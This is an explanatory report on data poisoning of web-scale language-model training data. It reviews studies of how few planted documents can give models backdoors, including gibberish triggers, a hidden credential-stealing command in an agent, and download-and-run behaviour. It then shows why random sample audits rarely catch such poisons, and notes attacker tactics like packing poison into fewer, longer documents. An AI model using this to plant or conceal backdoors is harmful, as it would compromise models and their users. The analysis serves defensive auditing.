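# Why random samples miss rare poisoned documents in web-scale training data, and what other checks can add

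## How web training data is assembled and what a sample audit is for

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer does not want. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable to it because their developers take most of the training text from the public web, where nearly anyone can publish. There is far too much text to read in full, so people read a random sample and judge the whole collection by it. This works very well for many purposes, but poisoned documents are hard to find this way because an attacker may need only a few hundred of them among hundreds of millions of harmless ones, and a reader who comes across one may not recognise it.

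A language model processes text as tokens, each a common word or a fragment of a word. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Later stages use far less data and turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The pretraining text is made up of documents, which are usually the text of one web page each but can also be scientific papers or files of computer code. The corpus is the whole collection, and N is the number of documents in it.

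### From web page to corpus

Web training data is first collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Many developers do not crawl the web themselves but download the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new one roughly every month. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a crawl of almost the same size took two weeks, covered 40.2 million hosts, and included 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. About a third of the material was therefore new, and no check of an older archive could have covered it.

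The next steps are visible in unusual detail for Olmo 3, a family of models released with its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many web documents remained after each step, starting from 104 Common Crawl archives.

| Step | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
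| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the training mix | 3.15 billion |

Text extraction strips the code, menus and other boilerplate from each saved page and keeps the prose. Filters then drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are very short or very long, are full of symbols or internal repetition, contain common spam phrases, or are not in English. Deduplication removes documents or passages that are identical or nearly identical to others, which eliminates three quarters of what is left. Finally, a small program scores each remaining document for quality within its topic, and the developers choose how much of each topic and quality band to train on. They leave out much of the low-scoring text and repeat the highest-scoring text up to seven times, so the model can train on the same document more than once.

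Other developers use much the same process. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes extracting text from Common Crawl data up to October 2025, filtering it by address and language, and removing duplicates.

These steps remove spam, clutter and copies, but they do not test for malicious intent. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planted text on pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and applied the Olmo 3 filters to the pages where the text had survived extraction. About 5.5% of those pages passed, compared with 7.2% when the same pages had their original text, a difference the researchers did not regard as significant. So the pipeline discards most poisoned pages for the same reason that it discards most pages of any kind, and the poisoned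 pages that remain can still be enough to affect a model.

### Poisons, backdoors and triggers

A poison is a document that someone adds to the training data to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. The poison count, K, is the number of poisons in the corpus, and the poison rate is K/N, their share of all documents. Some poisons are meant to have a general effect, such as making the model prefer one company's products. Others create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a string of characters or a situation.

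In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried a harmless example of poisoning, in which a model writes English as usual but switches to German after a trigger. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), from halfway through its pretraining and continued the training with poisoned text mixed in. They measured how often the model switched after the trigger, how often it stayed in English without one, and how often it stayed in English after a string that resembled the trigger. In the successful runs, the model almost always switched after the trigger, and its behaviour on the other two kinds of prompt did not get worse.

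That pattern explains why ordinary tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor. A developer typically asks the model thousands of questions and scores the answers. If no question contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor answers much as a clean one would. Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor at a later stage of training, and the poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one. Guessing the trigger does not help much either, because a tester who gets close sees no hint of how close the guess was.

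Hence the interest in the training data, where the poisons sit in plain text whether or not anyone knows the trigger.

### Draw, read, count, infer

In a random-sample audit, the auditor draws n documents from the corpus so that every document has the same chance of selection. Reviewers read each one against a written list of faults and count how many documents show each fault. The auditor then uses the share of faulty documents in the sample to estimate the share in the corpus, with a margin of error that narrows as n grows.

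The best-known sample audit of language data is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), which examined five public datasets of multilingual web text. Each dataset consists of many smaller corpora, one per language or language pair, most of which no one had checked sentence by sentence. The researchers recruited 51 volunteers who were proficient in about 70 languages between them. They drew 100 random lines from each corpus (fewer where the corpus was smaller), and one volunteer labelled each line as correct, a wrong translation, the wrong language, or not language at all. A native speaker could label 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while a volunteer who didn't know the corpus's language might need two hours with dictionaries and web searches.

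| Dataset | Sentences read | Sentences in dataset | Correct, each language weighted equally | Correct, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 8,037 | 907 million | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 2,214 | 521 million | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 1,997 | 95 million | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 3,517 | 8.4 billion | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 5,314 | 8.5 billion | 72% | 93% |

Of the 205 corpora, 87 had less than 50% usable text, and 15 yielded no correct sentences. Across the five datasets, the volunteers read about 21,000 of 18.4 billion sentences, or about one in 870,000. This was enough because the faults were common, and the share of a corpus that is read hardly matters here. If half the lines in a corpus are junk, a random sample of 100 will contain about 50 junk lines whether the corpus holds ten thousand lines or ten billion.

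The two right-hand columns carry a warning about the first step, the draw. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that a random line from the whole of mC4 has a better than 63% chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, all of them in nearly perfect condition. An auditor who drew from the dataset as a whole would have seen mostly good text and could have passed over small languages whose corpora were worthless. The faults came to light because the researchers sampled each language separately and gave most of their attention to the smallest. (The price is that their figures do not describe the datasets as a whole, as they acknowledge.)

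Later audits have used the same method. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of text in Lombard, a regional language of northern Italy and Switzerland, found about a quarter of its WikiMatrix sample usable, close to the average that the 2021 audit had found for that dataset. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports samples of 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls, for each language that its researchers spoke. Unnatural-looking text was about half as common in the newer Common Crawl material as in the other three groups, which can help in choosing crawls for the next release. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes the successor dataset, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues had speakers of 23 languages inspect an average of 348 random documents each. They estimated that 66 to 75% of the Bosnian data was in another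 language, mostly Serbian, a problem common enough for a sample of that size to reveal.

A sample audit becomes less reliable as a fault gets rarer, and it can miss faults that still affect a few documents in every thousand. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) examined 26.5 million Slovak web documents that had already been through a standard filtering pipeline. In one comparison, a language model read the opening of 300 randomly chosen documents and proposed rules for picking out defective ones. It identified a machine-generated content farm that made up 5.32% of the corpus and would be expected to supply about 16 of the 300 documents. None of its proposals matched the groups of adult spam that the researchers found by other means, each of which made up 0.20 to 0.39% of the corpus. A sample of 300 should contain roughly one page from each such group, and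 one odd page is easily mistaken for an isolated case.

### A corpus too large to read

Poisons can be far rarer than that. For example, suppose a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the amount on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, contains 250 poisoned documents, a number that was enough to create a backdoor in their experiments. If we assume an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus contains N = 260 million documents.

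The assumed document length is a round number but a fair one. The counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for their full pool of source data work out to about 930 tokens per document. In the four large web datasets that Oepen and colleagues compared, the averages for the English and multilingual portions ranged from 695 to 1,266. At those extremes, the same 260 billion tokens would make about 374 million or 205 million documents, so the true N for such a corpus could differ from the assumed one by tens of percent. Poisoned documents would still make up close to one in a million, which is about 2,000 times rarer than the rarest of the Slovak spam groups.

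Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called manually checking each example infeasible at web scale in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, and the arithmetic supports them. At one minute per document, reading 260 million documents would take about 4.3 million hours, or about 2,170 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Even this assumes fast reading, since 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words, and few people can read that many carefully in a minute. A staff of one thousand would need a little over two years, and Common Crawl would publish about two dozen more archives in that time.

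The example corpus is also small by current standards. The training data of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* has about 80 times as many tokens. One reader would need about 80,000 working years to read the 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 pool.

Human readers can only check a sample. One person working at the same pace for a full year would get through 120,000 documents, or 0.046% of the example corpus. That would be a very large audit for this field, where a few hundred documents per language is normal.

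Such an audit can miss a poison in two ways. First, the sample may contain no poisoned documents. Even perfect reviewers would then find nothing, and their result would look the same if the whole corpus were clean. Second, the sample may contain a poison that the reviewer judges harmless. A larger sample makes the first failure less likely, but it doesn't help if reviewers would pass every poison they saw. How often reviewers miss a poison depends on the poison and the reviewer, and careful readers disagree even about simpler judgments. When Oepen and colleagues had two people read Czech web text and mark what seemed unnatural, one marked 34% of the text and the other 1%.

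## How many poisoned documents are enough: count versus rate

The fewer poisoned documents an attacker needs, the harder it is for a random sample to catch them. One claim is that the attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, so the number of poisoned documents K must grow in proportion to the corpus size N. The other is that a fixed number is enough for a corpus of any size, so the poison rate K/N shrinks as N grows.

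A single corpus cannot show whether the count or the rate of poisoned documents matters, because each count in it corresponds to one rate. The two claims lead to increasingly different predictions as corpora grow, and larger models are trained on larger corpora. Under a common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. That is 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion, the size of the example corpus, for one with 13 billion parameters.

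| Corpus | Documents, at 1,000 tokens each | Poisons needed if the share must be 0.1% | Poison rate if 250 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million | 12,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 260,000 | 1 in 1.04 million |
| 20.7 trillion tokens (JoyAI-LLM Flash) | 20.7 billion | 20.7 million | 1 in 83 million |

If the first claim is right and poisoning requires a fixed share of the corpus, larger corpora are harder to poison. An attacker would have to get 20.7 million documents into the largest of these corpora, and an auditor would be looking for one document in a thousand at any size. If the second is right and a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker needs no more documents as the corpus grows, but they become rarer and harder for an auditor to find. The figure of 250 comes from experiments on up to 260 billion tokens, so the last row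 extrapolates to about 80 times that amount.

### Poisoning by percentage

Early experiments on pretraining expressed the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on text in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They then put each model through post-training (the stages after pretraining) on clean data and checked whether the planted behaviour remained.

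The researchers tested four attacks, each in separate models. The denial-of-service attack made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and some of the finished assistants did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat confidential text from its instructions, also persisted in the finished assistants, as did a general bias towards one product or one false fact, which needed no trigger. The fourth attack was meant to make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger, but it failed. The trigger disrupted the model's answers without making them measurably less safe than a clean model's. The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish backdoor. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%.

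These results can't distinguish the first claim from the second, although they are often read as support for the first. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens changed in proportion to the rate. A rate of 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and 0.001% always meant one million.

The percentages also become less realistic as corpora grow. Zhang and colleagues argued that poisoning 0.1% of the data was practical because an attacker might alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the data for an earlier OLMo model, and so poison up to 0.27% of the total. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents in the newer Olmo 3 data, so even an attacker who rewrote every article would poison less than 0.1% of the documents.

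### Fixing the count and letting the corpus grow

Souly and colleagues separated the two claims by holding the number of poisons constant across models and corpora of different sizes. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight pairings of model and corpus. To each pairing they added 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random positions. They ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups with three different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, for 72 models in all.

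The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ ),

where pₜ is the probability of the t-th token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, once with the trigger and once without, and took the difference in perplexity. They regarded an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was noticeably degraded by then.

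With 250 or 500 poisons, models of every size ended training with an increase above 200. With 100 poisons, the attack failed at every size. The poisons averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, even though the poisoning rate was more than 20 times lower.

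The change came abruptly. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, describes the charts in its own account. In the runs with 500 poisons, all four model sizes began to respond to the trigger 20 to 25% of the way through training, after roughly 100 to 125 poisons. In the runs with 250, the response began between about 45% and 75% of the way through, depending on model size, after roughly 110 to 190 poisons. More poisons did not reliably make the final effect stronger. Models with 500 ended at increases of about 355 to 460, while the three larger models with 250 ended at roughly 400 to 500. For this behaviour, the minimum number of poisons needed lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and the main experiments did not try any number in between.

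In these experiments, the largest corpora always went with the largest models. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so this may have made up for the dilution of the poison. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text partly address this possibility. With model size fixed, the turning point came at about the same number of poisoned documents despite a fourfold difference in clean text.

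In a second group of experiments, with the English-to-German backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues tested poison rates from 0.1% to 5% over a fixed stretch of training. The success rate (the share of triggered prompts that set off the backdoor) depended mainly on how many poisons the model had already seen. However, the model needed more poisons when they arrived in dense clusters, perhaps because it has to adjust its parameters on several separate occasions to learn the behaviour. An attacker whose pages are scattered at random through a web corpus would rarely produce such clusters.

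Both studies are compatible with a threshold of a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens, though their headline figures seem further apart. In the share-based experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor was clear at one million poisoned tokens, and the next lower amount they tried was 100,000. In the count-based experiments, the backdoor failed at about 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and worked at 420,000. The measurements differ, since Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training.

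### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, selected set of examples. It takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, and the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success.

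The researchers also taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch languages. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the full set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That was 5 to 9% of the smallest set but only 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, because the number needed did seem to rise slightly. The researchers used a search program to find a simple formula that fitted these runs. With N as the number of examples in the fine-tuning set and K as the number of poisons,

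success rate ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^K).

Solving for K gives

K ≈ ln[ ln(N/2) / ln(1/success rate) ] / ln(1/0.9).

The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required K by about 17%. The rounded constant 0.9 makes the formula underestimate K, but the 17% does not depend on that constant. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well, so this one describes the range they tested but is a weak basis for predictions about corpora of trillions of tokens. Their formula for the Pythia experiments does not contain N.

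Other training choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each batch of examples moves the model's parameters. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of 16, the number of poisons needed for 80% success in GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90. Poisons also mostly failed when they all came at the start of fine-tuning. A developer's settings can therefore change the number of poisons needed several-fold, and an outside attacker would not know those settings.

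Two other groups found a threshold in the number of poisoned examples, though at very different levels. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold near 50 for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The same attack taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer "Sure" after the trigger and then stop without giving any harmful content, so poisoned examples can plant a response without achieving the attacker's purpose.

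*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) needed far more poisoned examples. The study trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software, to add a hidden command that steals credentials when a trigger is present. Its 161 fine-tuning runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This is good evidence that a high share of poisoned examples can't make up for too low a count, but weaker evidence about the effect of dilution, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

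### When a few hundred are not enough

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether a few hundred poisoned documents could give any model any behaviour, as the finding about 250 documents is sometimes taken to mean. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used three clean stages of post-training to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish and apparently harder to plant.

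The main experiments used 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking string that could occur naturally in a user's files. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. By that measure, the attack on the finished 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, while the average success rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. The first figure is relevant to an attacker who can wait through many uses of the agent and needs only one to work, but it overstates how reliable the backdoor is in a single use.

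A rare string was a much weaker trigger. Hu and colleagues tested it on the 4-billion-parameter model, lowering the poison rate while keeping the corpus at 100 billion tokens. Success fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents), and was 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The series had only one run at each rate, so there is no reason to think that 2,500 documents work better than 50,000. The true decline may also be less steep than the series suggests, because the 20.0% came from the best of three runs with different seeds, which ranged from 3.8 to 20.0% and averaged 10.5%. The researchers do have grounds for saying that the backdoor had not vanished, since the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

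They also trained smaller models on corpora matched to each model's size. The table combines those runs with the runs at the two lower rates in the series. Each result is for the rare trigger and comes from a single run.

| Poison documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
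| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary-looking trigger, 250 documents also gave 0.0% at all three sizes. That brings the number of 250-document runs with no successes to five, so a few hundred documents are not always enough.

The poisoned documents of Hu and colleagues were short, however, at about 200 tokens each, judging by the rates they report. Their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what 250 documents contained in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The two results therefore differ in the amount of poisoned text, as well as in the target behaviour and the post-training that followed. But document length can't explain the whole gap, because 2,500 of the short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, contained slightly more poisoned text than the successful gibberish attack used, and the success rate was still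 between 0 and 1.4%.

The bottom row of the table fits neither claim well. The same 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% success, so the count alone did not determine the outcome. The rate did not determine it either, because the smallest corpus had the highest rate and the lowest success. Much of this may be noise, given one run per cell and the wide spread between seeds at 0.1%. Hu and colleagues have shown that a harder behaviour needs more poisons. It is still unclear whether the number it needs stays constant as the corpus grows.

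The second claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. For a given behaviour and training method, the number of poisoned examples required seems to change little with the amount of clean data, but it can differ greatly between behaviours. It was a few dozen for some fine-tuning attacks, between 100 and 250 for gibberish in pretraining, and at least 750 for the hidden command. Even 100 million poisoned tokens were too few to make a model obey harmful requests after clean safety training.

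### How far the finding reaches

The largest model in the main experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it remains unclear how far the trend will hold in larger ones. There is some reason to expect it to continue, since the number of poisoned documents required did not rise between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found larger models more susceptible at a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1%. But the main experiments enlarged the model and the corpus together. A developer can also train a model of modest size on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which adds clean text without a larger model to offset it. The closest test of this in pretraining from scratch only doubled the usual amount of text, for models of up to 2 billion parameters.

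Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on only clean text, the attack's success rate slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in. This decline matters less for an ordinary web corpus, where randomly placed poisoned documents keep appearing until the end of pretraining. Post-training is a more serious obstacle to an attacker. In a simulated alignment stage, the researchers taught the models to answer German questions in English. The success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, where 50 to 100 such examples caused most of the drop.

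That test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Post-training that isn't aimed at a backdoor can leave it intact. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary-looking trigger scored 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. Zhang and colleagues found that three of their four behaviours survived. A developer who relies on post-training to remove poisons is therefore guessing what the poisons do. The 250-document result comes from models that had only been pretrained.

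Graf and colleagues found a similar loss for poisons that shift preferences without a trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with poisons that favoured one company or product over a rival, at rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of tokens. They then measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured name than a clean model did. In the largest model, the lowest rate produced an increase of 11.2 percentage points after pretraining but only 2.3 points after clean instruction tuning. At 0.1%, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at that rate, so here the tuning removed more of the effect in larger models.

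The same data allow a rough comparison of count and rate. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate, larger models trained on more poisoned tokens. The smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and its preference rose by 9.5 points before instruction tuning. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 at 0.001%, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. Other pairs match less closely. The 150-million-parameter model gained 16.0 points from about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model gained 11.2 points from about 520,000. Still, the number of poisoned tokens explains these results better than the rate does.

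For some harms the share remains the right measure. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a fine-tuning attack whose success followed the percentage of poisoned examples and not their number. A loss of general quality also appears to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. If Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and ε the share of tokens that are poisoned, their results follow

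Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a are constants fitted to the runs, both of which vary with the size of the model and the length of training. Under this formula, doubling the clean text around a small, fixed amount of poison roughly halves ε, which divides the damage by about 2^a. Dilution does protect a model against general decline. A backdoor is different because clean text seldom contains the trigger, and so gives the model little reason to unlearn what it does after one. (That explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly.)

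### The rates that an audit has to face

Most of these studies report poisoning rates as shares of tokens, but a random-sample audit draws documents. The share of tokens equals the share of documents only if poisoned documents are of average length. The table converts the main cases, assuming the corpus averages 1,000 tokens per document.

| Case | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned share of documents |
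|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, main experiments | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| Hu and colleagues, 2,500 poisons | 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 40,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 poisons, 600 million parameters | 1 in 29,000 | about 1 in 48,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 poisons, 13 billion parameters | 1 in 620,000 | about 1 in 1.04 million |
| 250 poisons in 20.7 trillion tokens (untested) | 1 in 49 million | about 1 in 83 million |

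An attacker can make a random sample less likely to include a poisoned document by putting the same amount of text into fewer, longer documents, provided that the attack still works in that form.

An auditor worried about a share-based attack with poisons of average length can plan for about one poisoned document in a thousand. For the gibberish backdoor, the auditor needs to plan for one in a million, which requires a sample about a thousand times larger for the same chance of containing a poison. Harder behaviours probably fall in between, but the auditor does not know in advance which behaviour an attacker has chosen. In a corpus larger than 260 million documents, 250 poisons would be rarer than one in a million, and each further doubling of the corpus would halve the rate.

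## The chance that a random sample contains a poison

The chance that a sample audit draws a poison depends on the corpus size N, the poison count K and the sample size n. To isolate the effect of the draw, we assume that reviewers recognise every poison they read and never flag a harmless document. *Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) describes the same simplification in arms-control inspection. Real reviewers do worse, so the detection probabilities below are best cases.

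### Deriving the miss probability

The auditor draws n documents without replacement, which means that no document can come up twice. Take the poisons one at a time. The first escapes if it is among the N − n unread documents, which has probability (N − n)/N. If it does escape, N − n − 1 of the other N − 1 documents are unread, so the next poison escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying K such factors gives the chance that the sample misses every poison:

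P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − K + 1)/(N − K + 1).

The detection probability is 1 − P(miss). Each factor after the first is slightly smaller than 1 − n/N, and 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), so

P(miss) ≤ (1 − n/N)^K ≤ e^(−nK/N).

For example, if 2 of 10 documents are poisons and the auditor reads 3, the exact chance of missing both is 7/10 × 6/9, or 46.7%. The two approximations give 49% and 54.9%. Both overstate the chance of a miss, but the error is tiny in a large corpus. In the example corpus, the exact value and (1 − n/N)^K differ by less than two parts in a million for the samples considered here.

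In the last expression, nK/N is the expected number of poisons in the sample. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, an auditor needs a sample large enough to contain three poisons on average to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

| Documents read | Poison rate 1 in 1,000 | Poison rate 1 in 10,000 | Example corpus, 1 in 1.04 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |
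| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 2.8% |
| 120,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10.9% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 3.1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A sample of 30,000 documents is therefore very likely to include a poison if one document in 10,000 is poisoned, but very unlikely to if only 250 in 260 million are. At that lower rate, a person who read one document a minute for a full working year would have about a one in nine chance of reading a poison. Oepen and colleagues' reviewers read an average of 348 documents per language, and a sample of that size would include a poison in about one of every 3,000 audits.

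### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who finds nothing will want to know how bad the corpus could still be. If the true poison rate is r, a sample of n documents comes up clean with probability of about (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n after n clean draws. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces it to articles from 1981 and 1983. It is common in medicine, where a new treatment may not yet have produced any cases of a given side effect. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses a 90% version with a bound of 2.303/n. The service never reports an upper bound below 1%, however many records it samples, so its clean results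 could not rule out poisoning at the far lower rates that matter here.

For poisoning, the bound is more informative as a count. A rate of 3/n in a corpus of N documents means 3N/n poisons. If the auditor finds no poison in 30,000 draws from the example corpus, they can say the corpus probably holds no more than 26,000 poisons, about a hundred times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. If they read for a year and find none, the bound falls to 6,500.

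Election auditors face the same difficulty when a result is close. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) considers a contest where an error rate of 2 ballots in 10,000 would matter. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 ballots would show no errors more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 2,000 would show none 67% of the time. According to the paper, establishing a lower rate would take a prohibitively large sample. The poison rate in the example corpus is about 200 times lower than 2 in 10,000.

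### Why the work grows with the corpus

The size of the population hardly matters when the faulty share is constant, as with the junk lines in multilingual datasets. Wendelberger (2015), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, calculated how many items Los Alamos National Laboratory must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defective item. If 3%, 5% or 10% of the items are defective, it must check 99, 59 or 29 respectively, whether the inventory holds 15,000 items or 10 million.

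With a fixed count of poisons, the result is different. Let f = n/N be the share of the corpus that the auditor reads. The chance of a miss is then (1 − f)^K, and setting it to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

This expression does not depend on N, so the auditor has to read a fixed share of the corpus, and the number of documents to read grows in proportion to N. For K = 250, the share is 1.19%.

| Corpus size | Documents to read if 1 in 10,000 is a poison | Documents to read if there are 250 poisons | Working years for one reader, 250 poisons |
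|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 30,000 | 143,000 | 1.2 |
| 260 million | 30,000 | 3.1 million | 26 |
| 15 billion | 30,000 | 179 million | 1,490 |
| 20.7 billion | 30,000 | 247 million | 2,050 |

An attacker who needs 250 documents does the same work in every row, provided that the count stays constant at the larger sizes.

The share of the corpus that must be sampled falls sharply as K rises, from 95% for a single poison to 26% for 10, 5.8% for 50 and 0.12% for 2,500. Behaviours that need thousands of poisons are therefore much easier to catch. In the example corpus, an audit of about 312,000 documents would have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 2,500 poisons, but reading them would take one person more than two and a half years.

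### The same formula in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civil plants to weapons, have used this calculation for decades. A plant operator declares how many containers it holds and how much material is in each. Someone who had removed material might hide the loss by overstating what the containers hold. Inspectors cannot measure every container, so they calculate how many they must check to have a good chance of picking at least one whose contents were falsely declared.

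Suppose a plant has N containers of x kilograms each, and that a diverter wants M kilograms. The diverter must falsify at least M/x containers. The IAEA (1982), in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, gives the sample size as

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M)),

where β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors are willing to accept. With M/x written as K and β as 0.05, this is the formula for poisons. In the manual's example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers of 20 kilograms of uranium, and the diverter wants 1,500 kilograms. That means 75 false containers, and inspectors must check 470, or 3.9% of the total. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the agency's formula never asks for more than three items too many in any case relevant to safeguards. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, derived almost the same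 expression, N(1 − e^(−3/K)), which gives 3.1 million documents for the example corpus.

Safeguards inspectors use the same formula, but their problem is easier than a corpus auditor's in several ways, most obviously scale. They check 3.9% of 12,000 containers, which is a few hundred measurements. An auditor would need to check only 1.19% of the example corpus, but that is 3.1 million documents.

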